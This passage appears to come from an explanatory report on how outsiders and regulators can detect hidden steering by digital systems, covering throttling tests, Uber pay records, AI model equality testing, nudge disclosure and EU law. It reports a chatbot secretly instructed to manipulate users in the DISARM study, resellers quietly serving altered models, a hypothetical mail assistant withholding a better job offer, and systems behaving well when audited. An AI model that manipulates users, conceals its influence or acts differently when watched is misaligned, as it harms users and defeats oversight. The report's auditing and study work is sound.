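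Wehe users' tests also showed the US company Sprint limiting Skype video calls. Wehe (2018) reports that the team could not reproduce this on a Sprint plan it had bought, perhaps because the limit applied only to certain plans. Sprint replied that it "does not single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way". The limit disappeared from users' tests at about the time of that reply, in autumn 2018. In laboratory tests in 2019, the team found no throttling of Skype but found that Sprint throttled particular video services. Sprint's denial was therefore wrong about individual content providers, and users' tests from most of 2018 contradict what it said about Skype.

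A difference between the two replays doesn't reveal which network caused it, because data may cross several companies' equipment. In *Measuring How Networks Manage Internet Traffic Helps Uphold Net Neutrality*, Shmeis describes an extension that sends data from two servers along routes that meet only inside the user's own provider. If both streams slow down as though they share one limit, the provider is probably responsible. A prototype traced the throttling to four of five US providers known to throttle video. It missed the fifth because that provider started throttling only after part of the data had gone through.

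### Pooling drivers' records

To find out how Uber's software treats drivers, outsiders need records of real trips, because they can't replay a driver's working day as they can a video.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used data that Uber drivers had obtained from the company. UK data protection law lets people request a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 UK drivers shared the results of their requests, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems, and the researchers had to work out what many of the fields meant.

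The researchers compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which reached London in early 2023. Before that, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under the new system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers can't see the fare in the app, and Uber bars them from asking passengers what they paid.

In the year after the change, Uber's median share was larger, and on some trips it reached 50%. Passengers paid more, while most drivers earned less per hour after inflation. Drivers also spent more of their time waiting unpaid for jobs, and pay for a trip became harder to predict from similar past trips. The increase in waiting is the result most relevant to control of timing and access, because Uber's software decides who gets the next job.

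Before this study, an Uber spokesman responded to press reports of shares as high as 47% by saying that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. But Uber's share can vary widely between trips without changing the average. If two passengers each pay £20 and the drivers get £18 and £10, Uber's average share is 30%, though it kept 10% of one fare and half of the other. Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers a weekly average, which wouldn't distinguish those trips from two on which it kept 30%. The increase in the median share is harder to reconcile with the spokesman's claim that Uber's share had been stable.

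The drivers volunteered through a group that campaigns for them, so they may not be typical. This matters less for a comparison over time than for a single average. If volunteers had always earned £1 an hour less than other drivers, the measured change in their pay would still be right. But the comparison would be misleading if the drivers who lost the most from dynamic pricing were the most likely to volunteer. The study also had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system, so other changes, such as more drivers on the road, could have caused some of the extra waiting.

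In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) describes a similar project in which 45 drivers shared records of 76,625 rides. On average, Uber took 30% of what passengers paid. This project too relied on volunteers, and Uber hadn't published when or where it changed its pricing, so the researchers couldn't cleanly separate rides before the change from rides after it.

### Comparing an AI model's answers with a reference

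Many companies sell access to AI models that someone else developed. They can save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization, or make other changes that affect the answers. Customers see only the text that comes back, which varies between requests even when the model hasn't changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes. The test compares a service with a reference copy of the model that the tester trusts.

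1. **Collect samples.** The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference, several times each. In one version, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked for ten continuations of each, or 250 answers from each side.
2. **Compute a distance.** The tester takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The average count is *A* for two answers from the reference, *B* for two from the service, and *C* for one from each. The distance is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
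3. **Judge it against chance.** One way is to mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two groups for each prompt, and compute the distance again. The tester repeats this many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

If the service runs the same model, *A*, *B* and *C* should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If they are instead 120, 130 and 110, the distance is 120 + 130 − 2 × 110 = 30. If only 4 of 1,000 random deals give a distance of 30 or more, such a result would be rare for identical models, and the tester can conclude that the service differs.

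In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected quantization and similar changes about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it in summer 2024 on four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Of the 31 combinations of company and model, 11 failed, whereas chance would explain less than one failure at the 1% threshold. All four of Perplexity's models failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as a completely different model would.

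Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers. One of them, Together AI, said it used quantization, but it passed every test. It may not have quantized the tested models, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Liang co-founded Together AI and disclosed this in the paper. None of the companies saw the results before publication, so the paper includes no replies from them.

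A service that fails this test isn't necessarily worse, since a company that quietly substituted a better model would also fail. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of accuracy differences.

The test also needs a reference model to compare the service with. Meta publishes its Llama models, which can serve this purpose, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their leading models. Their customers can compare a service with itself a month earlier. That shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it had a hidden limit from the start, as Claude Fable 5 did.

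Customers of a reseller can use the official service as their reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It applies model equality testing and a separate method, which identifies a model from its style of answering, to three of these services, and the two methods broadly agree. On one service, for example, the supposed GPT-5 gave answers to sets of mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the real model's. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the equality test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers the tester collected. A reseller could serve the right model for those questions and a cheaper one for others.

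### Changing one feature at a time

Campaigners can test whether a nightclub discriminates by sending people who are alike except for skin colour and seeing who gets in. Online, a tester can do the same with accounts or applications that differ in a single feature.

A tester who suspects that a social media feed hides posts with links to a rival service could publish pairs of posts that differ only in the link and count how many test followers see each. If 40% see the posts with the link and 60% see the others, the link may be responsible. But feeds vary by chance and over time, so the tester also needs to publish pairs of identical posts. If those typically differ by 2 percentage points, the 20-point gap suggests that the link matters, but if they typically differ by 25, the gap could be ordinary variation.

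The number of pairs a tester needs depends on how often the feature changes the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, measured this for credit decisions. They used a set of 1,000 bank customers' profiles to train 30 small neural networks to sort people into good and bad credit risks. They then took 50 profiles held out from training and swapped in other customers' values for employment, sex and status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner. Changing all four altered the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, while changing only sex and status altered it in 0.27%.

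If a change alters the decision with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get this chance below 1%, a tester would need about 106 pairs when changing all four features, but about 1,700 when changing only sex and status. Le Merrer and Trédan also state a 1% chance, but their figures of 160 and 2,555 pairs match a 0.1% chance.

These were small models in a laboratory, and a bank might not accept a hundred invented applications, let alone 1,700.

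### The bouncer problem

An operator's explanation of a decision may be worthless, though asking for one is easier than testing. Le Merrer and Trédan show why with the example of a bouncer who turns a man away because of his race but blames his white shoes. The man can check that his shoes are white and that he was refused entry, but both would be true whatever the bouncer's real reason.

They prove that one request can never expose such a lie. Suppose a lender uses age, which it isn't allowed to do, and refuses a 62-year-old applicant. It can always find another rule that ignores age and refuses the same person, then give that rule as its explanation. If the lender may consider only two yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone has a job and owns a home, there are four kinds of applicant and 16 possible rules, and each kind of applicant is refused by eight of them. In general, exactly half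 of the permitted rules agree with any single yes-or-no decision.

Comparing the answers to several requests can expose the lie. If the lender says it refused the 62-year-old because she doesn't own a home, but accepts a 45-year-old who is identical in every permitted respect, its explanation can't be the whole truth. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. A rule that ignores age must give both people the same answer, so one such pair proves that the lender uses something it shouldn't. They also prove that a lender which uses a forbidden feature must produce at least one incoherent pair somewhere.

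A tester who could try every possible applicant would therefore always catch the lender, but with 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations. In the worst case, only one pair of applicants exposes the lender. A tester who stops early without finding such a pair hasn't shown that the lender is honest.

The proof assumes a fixed rule that gives each applicant one of two answers, and a tester who knows all the permitted features. Many gatekeeping systems don't meet these assumptions. A recommender can show a user two items at once, so recommending one doesn't contradict recommending the other. With a chatbot, a single mismatch may be chance, so the tester has to compare averages again. If the assistant in the earlier example said that it held offer B until 16:30 for a virus scan, the jobseeker would have to find similar messages that arrived without delay to check this,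 and he might not know what the scanner considers similar.

### What a clean result can miss

If *n* independent tests all find no effect, the tester can be 95% confident that the effect's true rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 300 such tests rule out rates above 1%. To rule out a rate of 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic estimated for its hidden limit, a tester would need about 10,000.

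More tests don't help if they all miss the people affected. In January 2018, only 4.8% of Wehe's YouTube tests on Sprint showed throttling, and Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues suspected that it applied only to uncommon plans. If so, a tester with one phone on an ordinary plan could have run thousands of tests and found nothing. Pooling many people's results solves this only if the affected people take part and the analyst looks at them separately, because an effect on one person in a thousand would barely change the average.

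The system may also treat a tester differently from an ordinary user, so the results may not show how it treats everyone else. Test accounts tend to be new and to send many similar requests, which can make them look like spammers, so an operator may slow them down or block them. An operator may also recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that ordinary request limits alone can stop the search for an incoherent pair. The Uber study largely avoided this problem because its records came from drivers' normal work.

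### What overseers need from inside

A regulator or another overseer with access to the operator's systems can settle questions that outside tests leave open. At a minimum, the overseer needs a log that shows, for each decision, when an item was ready, when the person received it, which other options were available, and which version of the software decided. The log also has to include what the system held back, deleted or gave to someone else.

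The overseer also needs the rule behind those decisions. For the links on X, this might be a list of the delayed sites, showing when each was added and who approved it. The dates would establish when the delays began, which the Post's tests couldn't. A system that has learned its own behaviour may have no such list. The overseer would then need to know what the system is rewarded for and what information it uses. They would also need a working copy, so that they could change one feature in a million profiles without running into request limits.

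Neither the log nor the rule shows how the system affected people. To learn that, the overseer needs the records of the operator's experiments, including unpublished ones. If X had randomly left some readers' links at full speed, its records would show how many more of them reached Substack. The records should also cover outcomes the operator wasn't trying to improve, such as sleep among the reminder app's users.

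Internal records can also be wrong, by mistake or on purpose, so the overseer should keep testing from outside. If a regulator sends the mail assistant a test offer at 8:55 and receives it at 16:30, but the log gives 9:00 as the delivery time, the regulator has good reason to distrust the other entries.

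## Ways to make the influence visible

Regulators have to work hard to check a system whose operator never planned for checks. An operator can save them much of this work, and help its users, by building the system so that people can see how it controls timing and access. The table applies five such designs to the assistant that forwarded job offer A at 9:00 and held the better offer, B, until 16:30.

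| Design | What the assistant's operator would provide | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a reason | A message at 9:00: "A second offer is on hold until 16:30 while we summarise its contract" | The jobseeker, in time to wait |
| Readable record | A list of everything the assistant has held back, for how long and under which rule | Any jobseeker who looks |
| Published rule checked against logs | A public promise about delays, and an outside check that the assistant keeps it | The public and regulators |
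| Permanent holdout group | Regular figures comparing most users with a random group who get everything at once | The public and regulators, but only about averages |
| Settings held by the user | A switch for immediate delivery and a choice of order | The jobseeker, who also gets to decide |

### A notice when it happens

Of these designs, only a notice reaches people who aren't looking for anything. It has to arrive when the delay begins, rather than with offer B at 16:30. It should also give the reason for the delay, so that people can ask for the contract without a summary if that is what's holding B up, or treat B with caution if it is going through a fraud check.

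If the assistant delays 40 of the 120 messages it handles each day, a notice for each delay would interrupt the user almost as much as the messages themselves. The operator therefore has to limit notices to delays that matter, but the assistant shouldn't decide which ones do. If it misclassified offer B as a newsletter, it would also classify the delay as unimportant and send no notice. A fixed rule, such as sending a notice whenever a message from a person is delayed by more than an hour, doesn't depend on that decision. For the rest, a small counter on the screen ("6 messages on hold") would be enough.

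Giving reasons can also help people get around a rule. Suppose the assistant holds any message sent to more than a certain number of people, and there are 1,024 possible limits. A scammer who learns only whether each test message was held can find the limit in ten attempts by halving the range each time. If the notice states the limit, one held message is enough, so the operator might give only a general reason, such as "security check".

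Leaving out the notice wouldn't protect this rule for long, because the scammer could open an account with the assistant and time the messages as they arrived. A delay is easier to detect than a small drop in quality, which is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic's argument for hiding the limit in Fable 5 relied on that difficulty, though the company soon switched to notices.

### Do people choose differently once they know?

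Bovens thought nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Most experiments on this question have used defaults, which are options that take effect unless the person picks something else.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating which treatments they would want if they were near death and too ill to say. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had answers already ticked, randomly chosen to favour either prolonging life or avoiding discomfort. Some participants learned beforehand that their form would have ticked answers and that other people's forms had the opposite ones. The rest learned this only after finishing the first form. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

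| | Chose comfort when the first form favoured comfort | Chose comfort when the first form favoured prolonging life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Blank second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

A warning seems to have weakened the default without removing its effect. The last row is a bad sign for late notices. Those people knew what had happened and could start again on a blank form, yet they still leaned towards the answers that the first form had ticked for them. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers making imaginary decisions, so the percentages might differ elsewhere. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.)

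In most later experiments, defaults still influenced people who had been told about them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. If a covert nudge led 50% of people to choose an option, a disclosed nudge would lead about 55% to do so.

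That small advantage may not be real. Two standard corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, reduced it to roughly zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that disclosure strengthens defaults, though it gives little reason to think that disclosure generally weakens them.

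Where disclosure did seem to help, the wording may have been the reason. Bruns and colleagues note that several of the messages openly asked people to help the researchers. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, calls a nudge with a notice attached a "double nudge" and cites an experiment in which the notice alone influenced people more than the default did. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, likewise report that proactively disclosing digital defaults increased compliance with them. An operator could exploit this with a notice such as "We held this offer so that you could give the first one proper thought", which discloses the delay but also promotes offer A.

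Some notices had no effect because people didn't take them in. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge a notice had just described. In one pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a notice, and almost 60% noticed it with one. One exception to the general pattern was an experiment on donating a small bonus to charity, in which disclosing the default cut the share of people who gave from 62% to 50%.

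Only a few of these studies tested the ordering or placement of options. Michaelsen describes one that ordered products by carbon footprint, where telling shoppers about the order didn't change what they chose. In a field experiment at a take-away food counter, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* found that fruit sold about as well with a sign explaining the purpose of the nudge as without one. The sign gave healthier eating as the aim but didn't mention that the fruit had been moved.

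None of the studies in these two reviews appears to have disclosed a delay or a missing option, so their results may not apply to those cases. Telling someone that a box on a form was already ticked doesn't change the available answers, but telling a jobseeker that a second offer exists gives him a new reason to wait. The notice could therefore change his decision even if he doesn't mind being influenced. Researchers could test this by holding back a better offer from everyone in an experiment and telling a random half that it was coming.

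The evidence on defaults suggests that operators can respect people by telling them about a default, even if this doesn't change what they do. Someone who knowingly keeps a default has had the chance to object, complain or use another service. An operator therefore can't easily defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would stop its nudge from working, and it also can't claim that a notice has cancelled the nudge's effect. Operators also have a selfish reason to disclose early. According to Michaelsen, some studies found that people thought worse of whoever had set a default when they learned about it afterwards, while other studies found no such damage when people were told in advance.

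### Flagging manipulation during a conversation

A notice had a much larger effect in an experiment with a manipulative chatbot. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built DISARM, an interface that flags manipulative tactics while a person chats with a language model. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial follows. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. The user can open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve. A collapsed summary of the whole conversation stays in a corner of the screen.

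The researchers chose this layout after watching 12 people use a prototype. People found the prototype's permanent side panel, which listed every tactic so far, overwhelming and rarely used it. They did read the tags, which needed no extra effort, so the final version kept them and replaced the panel with the folded summary.

In the main experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. A random 238 used DISARM and the other 250 used an ordinary chat window. Before and after a conversation of seven to ten messages, participants rated how true a related statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings moved towards the belief the chatbot was promoting by an average of 3.3 points with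 DISARM, 78% less than the 15.3 points without it.

DISARM changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their plans. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale with the flags and 5.0 without them. Their intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less relative to how much it usually varies. People often pushed back, usually against the advice itself. About 40% of their messages simply continued the conversation, 28% argued with what the chatbot had said, 24% asked it to answer differently or turned down a suggestion, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

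Two differences may explain why disclosure worked here but barely weakened defaults. The chatbot's influence depended on people trusting its advice, and the flags gave them a reason not to, whereas a default can work through inertia, which doesn't require trust. The flags also identified a harmful motive, while many of the nudges in the other experiments served causes such as health or charity. No experiment has compared these explanations directly.

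Everyone in the study who saw the tags had also seen the general warning, so the warning alone might account for much of the effect. No one in the study used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so the results don't show whether such flags would also put people off good advice. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", in which users keep talking to a manipulative system because the warnings make it feel safe.

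DISARM also depended on information that an outsider wouldn't have. The researchers instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and the interface based its flags on that plan. Two of the researchers also tried to label manipulation in 100 replies from the text alone, and they agreed only moderately. A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict.

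Delays are easier to flag than manipulative language. Deciding whether a sentence is manipulative takes judgement, but the assistant's operator can tell from two timestamps that offer B was delayed by seven and a half hours. An operator could report every delay even if it couldn't reliably detect manipulative language.

### A record of what the system held back

A record gives people the same information as a notice without interrupting them. For offer B, the entry might look like this:

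| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Job offer by email from employer B |
| Arrived | 8:50 |
| Ready to deliver | 9:00 |
| Delivered | 16:30 |
| Time on hold | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Rule | R14: contracts of more than 20 pages wait for the afternoon summary |
| Without this rule | Delivery at 9:00, alongside offer A |
| Delivered during the hold | Offer A (9:00) and 31 other messages |
| Decided by | Scheduling software, version 8.2; no human involved |
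| Your options | Deliver long contracts at once from now on; report a mistake |

The line "Without this rule" covers only when B would have arrived. The operator can work that out, but it can't know whether the jobseeker would have taken the job.

The assistant has to create the entry when it starts holding a message, and leave the delivery time blank. A jobseeker who checks at 11:00 can then see that an offer is waiting. An entry that appears only when the message does will be as late as a notice at 16:30. The assistant also has to record messages that it deletes or never delivers, since the user has no other way to find out about them.

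Such a record can be useful even if only a few people read it, and DISARM's neglected side panel suggests that most won't. One user who notices that long contracts are always delayed until the afternoon can tell the others, and users who pool their entries can check whether the delayed jobs pay better. This comes close to meeting Bovens's condition that a watchful person should be able to recognise the influence.

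The record also creates a privacy risk, because it collects in one place everything the assistant held back from the user. If the jobseeker's current employer manages his email account, an entry for offer B could reveal that he is looking for another job. The operator could reduce the risk by erasing the sender and subject after 30 days and keeping only the times and the rule. The remaining data could still reveal a pattern of delays, but not whether better-paid offers were delayed longer.

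On some platforms, a full record would reveal information about other people. When the ride-hailing software gave Ana the £8 station trip, it gave Ben the £30 airport trip. The platform could leave Ben's name out of Ana's record of missed jobs and say only that a £30 trip went to another driver because this saved passengers a total of five minutes of waiting. In a small town, Ana might still easily guess who the other driver was.

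Entries are also hard to write for a system that learned its behaviour. If the assistant held B because a model gave B a low priority score, there may be no rule like R14 to name. The operator could still report the score, the delay and what the user received in the meantime. But the operator shouldn't invent a reason afterwards, since a plausible explanation can be false.

### A published rule, checked against the logs

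The operator could also publish a rule precise enough for someone else to test, such as "No message from a person waits more than 30 minutes, except during a security check." An auditor with access to the logs could write a short program to check every entry for violations. A rule like "We may delay messages to improve your experience" is too vague to test this way, because almost any behaviour would fit it.

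This works even for a system that nobody fully understands. An operator that can't explain why its model holds a particular message can still program a limit on how long messages can be held. The auditor then checks the limit without examining the model.

An auditor also needs protection against an operator that edits its logs after a complaint. The operator can run each day's log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and send that string to the regulator the same evening. If someone later changes even one delivery time, the log will produce a different string. A matching string shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but the original entries could still be false, so the regulator still has to send test messages.

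A system can follow its published rule and still steer people. Rule R14 mentions only contract length, but better-paid jobs tend to come with longer contracts. If the system holds 60% of offers above the median salary until the afternoon but only 15% of the others, jobseekers will accept too many badly paid jobs even though every entry complies with the rule. The auditor therefore has to compare how the system treated different kinds of offer, which requires salary data that the operator might have no other reason to keep.

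Publishing a rule helps people who want to get around it, which isn't always harmful. An employer that reads R14 might cut its contract to 20 pages, which doesn't harm the jobseeker. But a scammer who learned that messages under 50 words skip the security check could do a lot of harm, so the operator might publish the limit on delays and show its security rules only to the auditor.

### A permanent holdout group

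To measure how the assistant affects people, the operator could permanently set aside a random 1% of its users and give them every message as it arrives. It would keep the security checks, since nobody should receive scams for the sake of an experiment. Once a year it would publish how outcomes differed between this group and everyone else. It should choose the outcomes in advance and include some that it isn't trying to improve, such as how many jobseekers accepted the better of two offers.

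With a million users, the holdout group would have 10,000 people. If about half of them had a given outcome, the margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect effects that no individual could notice. The holdout group is much less useful for studying small groups of users. If one user in 100 is looking for a job, it includes only about 100 jobseekers, and the margin of error for them grows to about 10 points. A published average effect close to zero could hide serious harm to them.

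If the assistant helps people, the 10,000 in the holdout group go without that help. The operator could replace them every year so that no one goes without it for long, but then it couldn't measure effects that take several years to develop. It would also have to decide whether to ask people's permission. If it recruits only volunteers, it can still assign them at random, but the results may not apply to people who declined.

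The method also assumes that leaving some people alone doesn't affect the rest. This is roughly true of one person's inbox but not of dispatch, because every trip the software gives to a driver in the holdout group is a trip another driver doesn't get. A ride-hailing company would do better to switch its matching software on and off at random for whole cities or hours and compare the results.

### Settings the user controls

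Settings let the user change the system's behaviour as well as learn about it. The jobseeker might choose to receive messages immediately from anyone who has written to him before, and to receive newsletters together in the evening.

He could also test the assistant by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to switch on immediate delivery, then comparing the two sets of days. A week or two would probably show how long the assistant usually holds his messages, but not whether the delays lead him to worse decisions, because he makes too few important ones.

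Most people keep the default settings. An operator can also discourage them from switching, for instance by removing the spam filter along with the delays or by restoring the operator's preferred setting every time the app restarts. A setting is useful only if the system applies it. In 2025, ChatGPT users who had picked a model from the menu found that a different one was answering some of their messages.

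Settings may also shift responsibility onto the user. If the jobseeker loses the better job, the operator can point out that he could have switched on immediate delivery. That reply is fair only if he knew the assistant delayed job offers, so settings need to come with a notice or a record.

### What European law requires

Three European Union laws require some of this visibility or restrict hidden influence directly, but none would clearly require the assistant's operator to tell the jobseeker that offer B was on hold.

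The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires both event disclosure and policy disclosure. Article 17 requires event disclosure from services that host users' content. If a service restricts someone's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give that person a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins. Restrictions include removing a post and demoting it in a ranking. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, whether the service used automated means, how to challenge the decision and, where relevant, how long the restriction will last. The law exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so spammers don't receive statements they could learn from.

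This duty protects the person who posted the content, not the readers who never see it. It also covers a delay only if the service imposes it on the grounds that the content is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform that slowed links because they led to a rival, without making either claim, doesn't appear to owe anyone a statement under Article 17.

Article 27 covers policy disclosure. Online platforms, except small ones, must explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some count for more than others, and what options users have to change them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which is a limited form of user-held setting. These rules concern the order and prominence of items, so they would cover a preference for recent posts but don't clearly cover holding a notification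 until the evening. The Act's preamble also excludes email and private messaging from the definition of online platforms, so the mail assistant probably has no duties under Article 27.

The Platform Work Directive goes further on timing. It covers people who find work through apps, including drivers, couriers, cleaners and translators. Platforms must explain the automated systems they use to monitor workers and to make decisions about matters such as access to jobs, pay and working time. This is policy disclosure, and it should include how the software assigns jobs, which largely determines how long people wait for work. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), workers from several countries describe spending 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay.

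The directive also requires event disclosure for the most serious decisions. A platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for an explanation of other automated decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* also lists rights to human review of significant decisions and to contest those that affect working conditions. A right to ask helps less when the worker doesn't know about the decision. Ana could ask why she got the £8 trip, but she has no reason to ask about a £30 trip that never appeared on her screen.

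Workers' representatives may be better placed to ask such questions, because platforms must inform and consult them before introducing or substantially changing these systems. The information can also affect whether a worker counts as an employee. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), employment status depends mainly on how the work is actually done, including the platform's use of automated monitoring and decision-making. A detailed account of how an app controls its drivers could therefore help them prove they are employees, so platforms have a reason to keep their explanations vague.

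For most workers, these rights did not yet exist in national law in early December 2026. A directive binds governments, which must then pass laws that bind companies. The deadline for passing them was 2 December, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that only four countries met it. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Human Rights Watch reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft as of late November. The European Commission can now start proceedings against the late countries, which may lead to fines.

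Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain conduct rather than requiring policy disclosure or event disclosure. It prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

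The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act was narrower than the final text. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft for concentrating on subliminal techniques, which hide a message's content from the person who receives it. In Cohen's view, influence is manipulative when the intention behind it is hidden, even if the content is visible. This matters for timing because a delayed job offer contains no hidden image or sound. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which could include such a delay.

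The law can cover techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if that wasn't their objective and nobody intended the harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission takes the view that the ban can also apply when a system has learned manipulative techniques that its provider didn't intend. The Commission contrasts these with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

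The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most everyday steering. Before the law was final, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* argued that it should count harm to people's time and autonomy. But the final preamble emphasises physical and psychological health and financial interests, so an app that wastes 20 minutes of someone's evening is unlikely to break the law. The jobseeker has a better case because a lower salary harms his financial interests. He would still have to prove that the delay was a manipulative or deceptive technique, not a slow way of summarising contracts. The ban doesn't require the operator to give him the record he would need to prove this.
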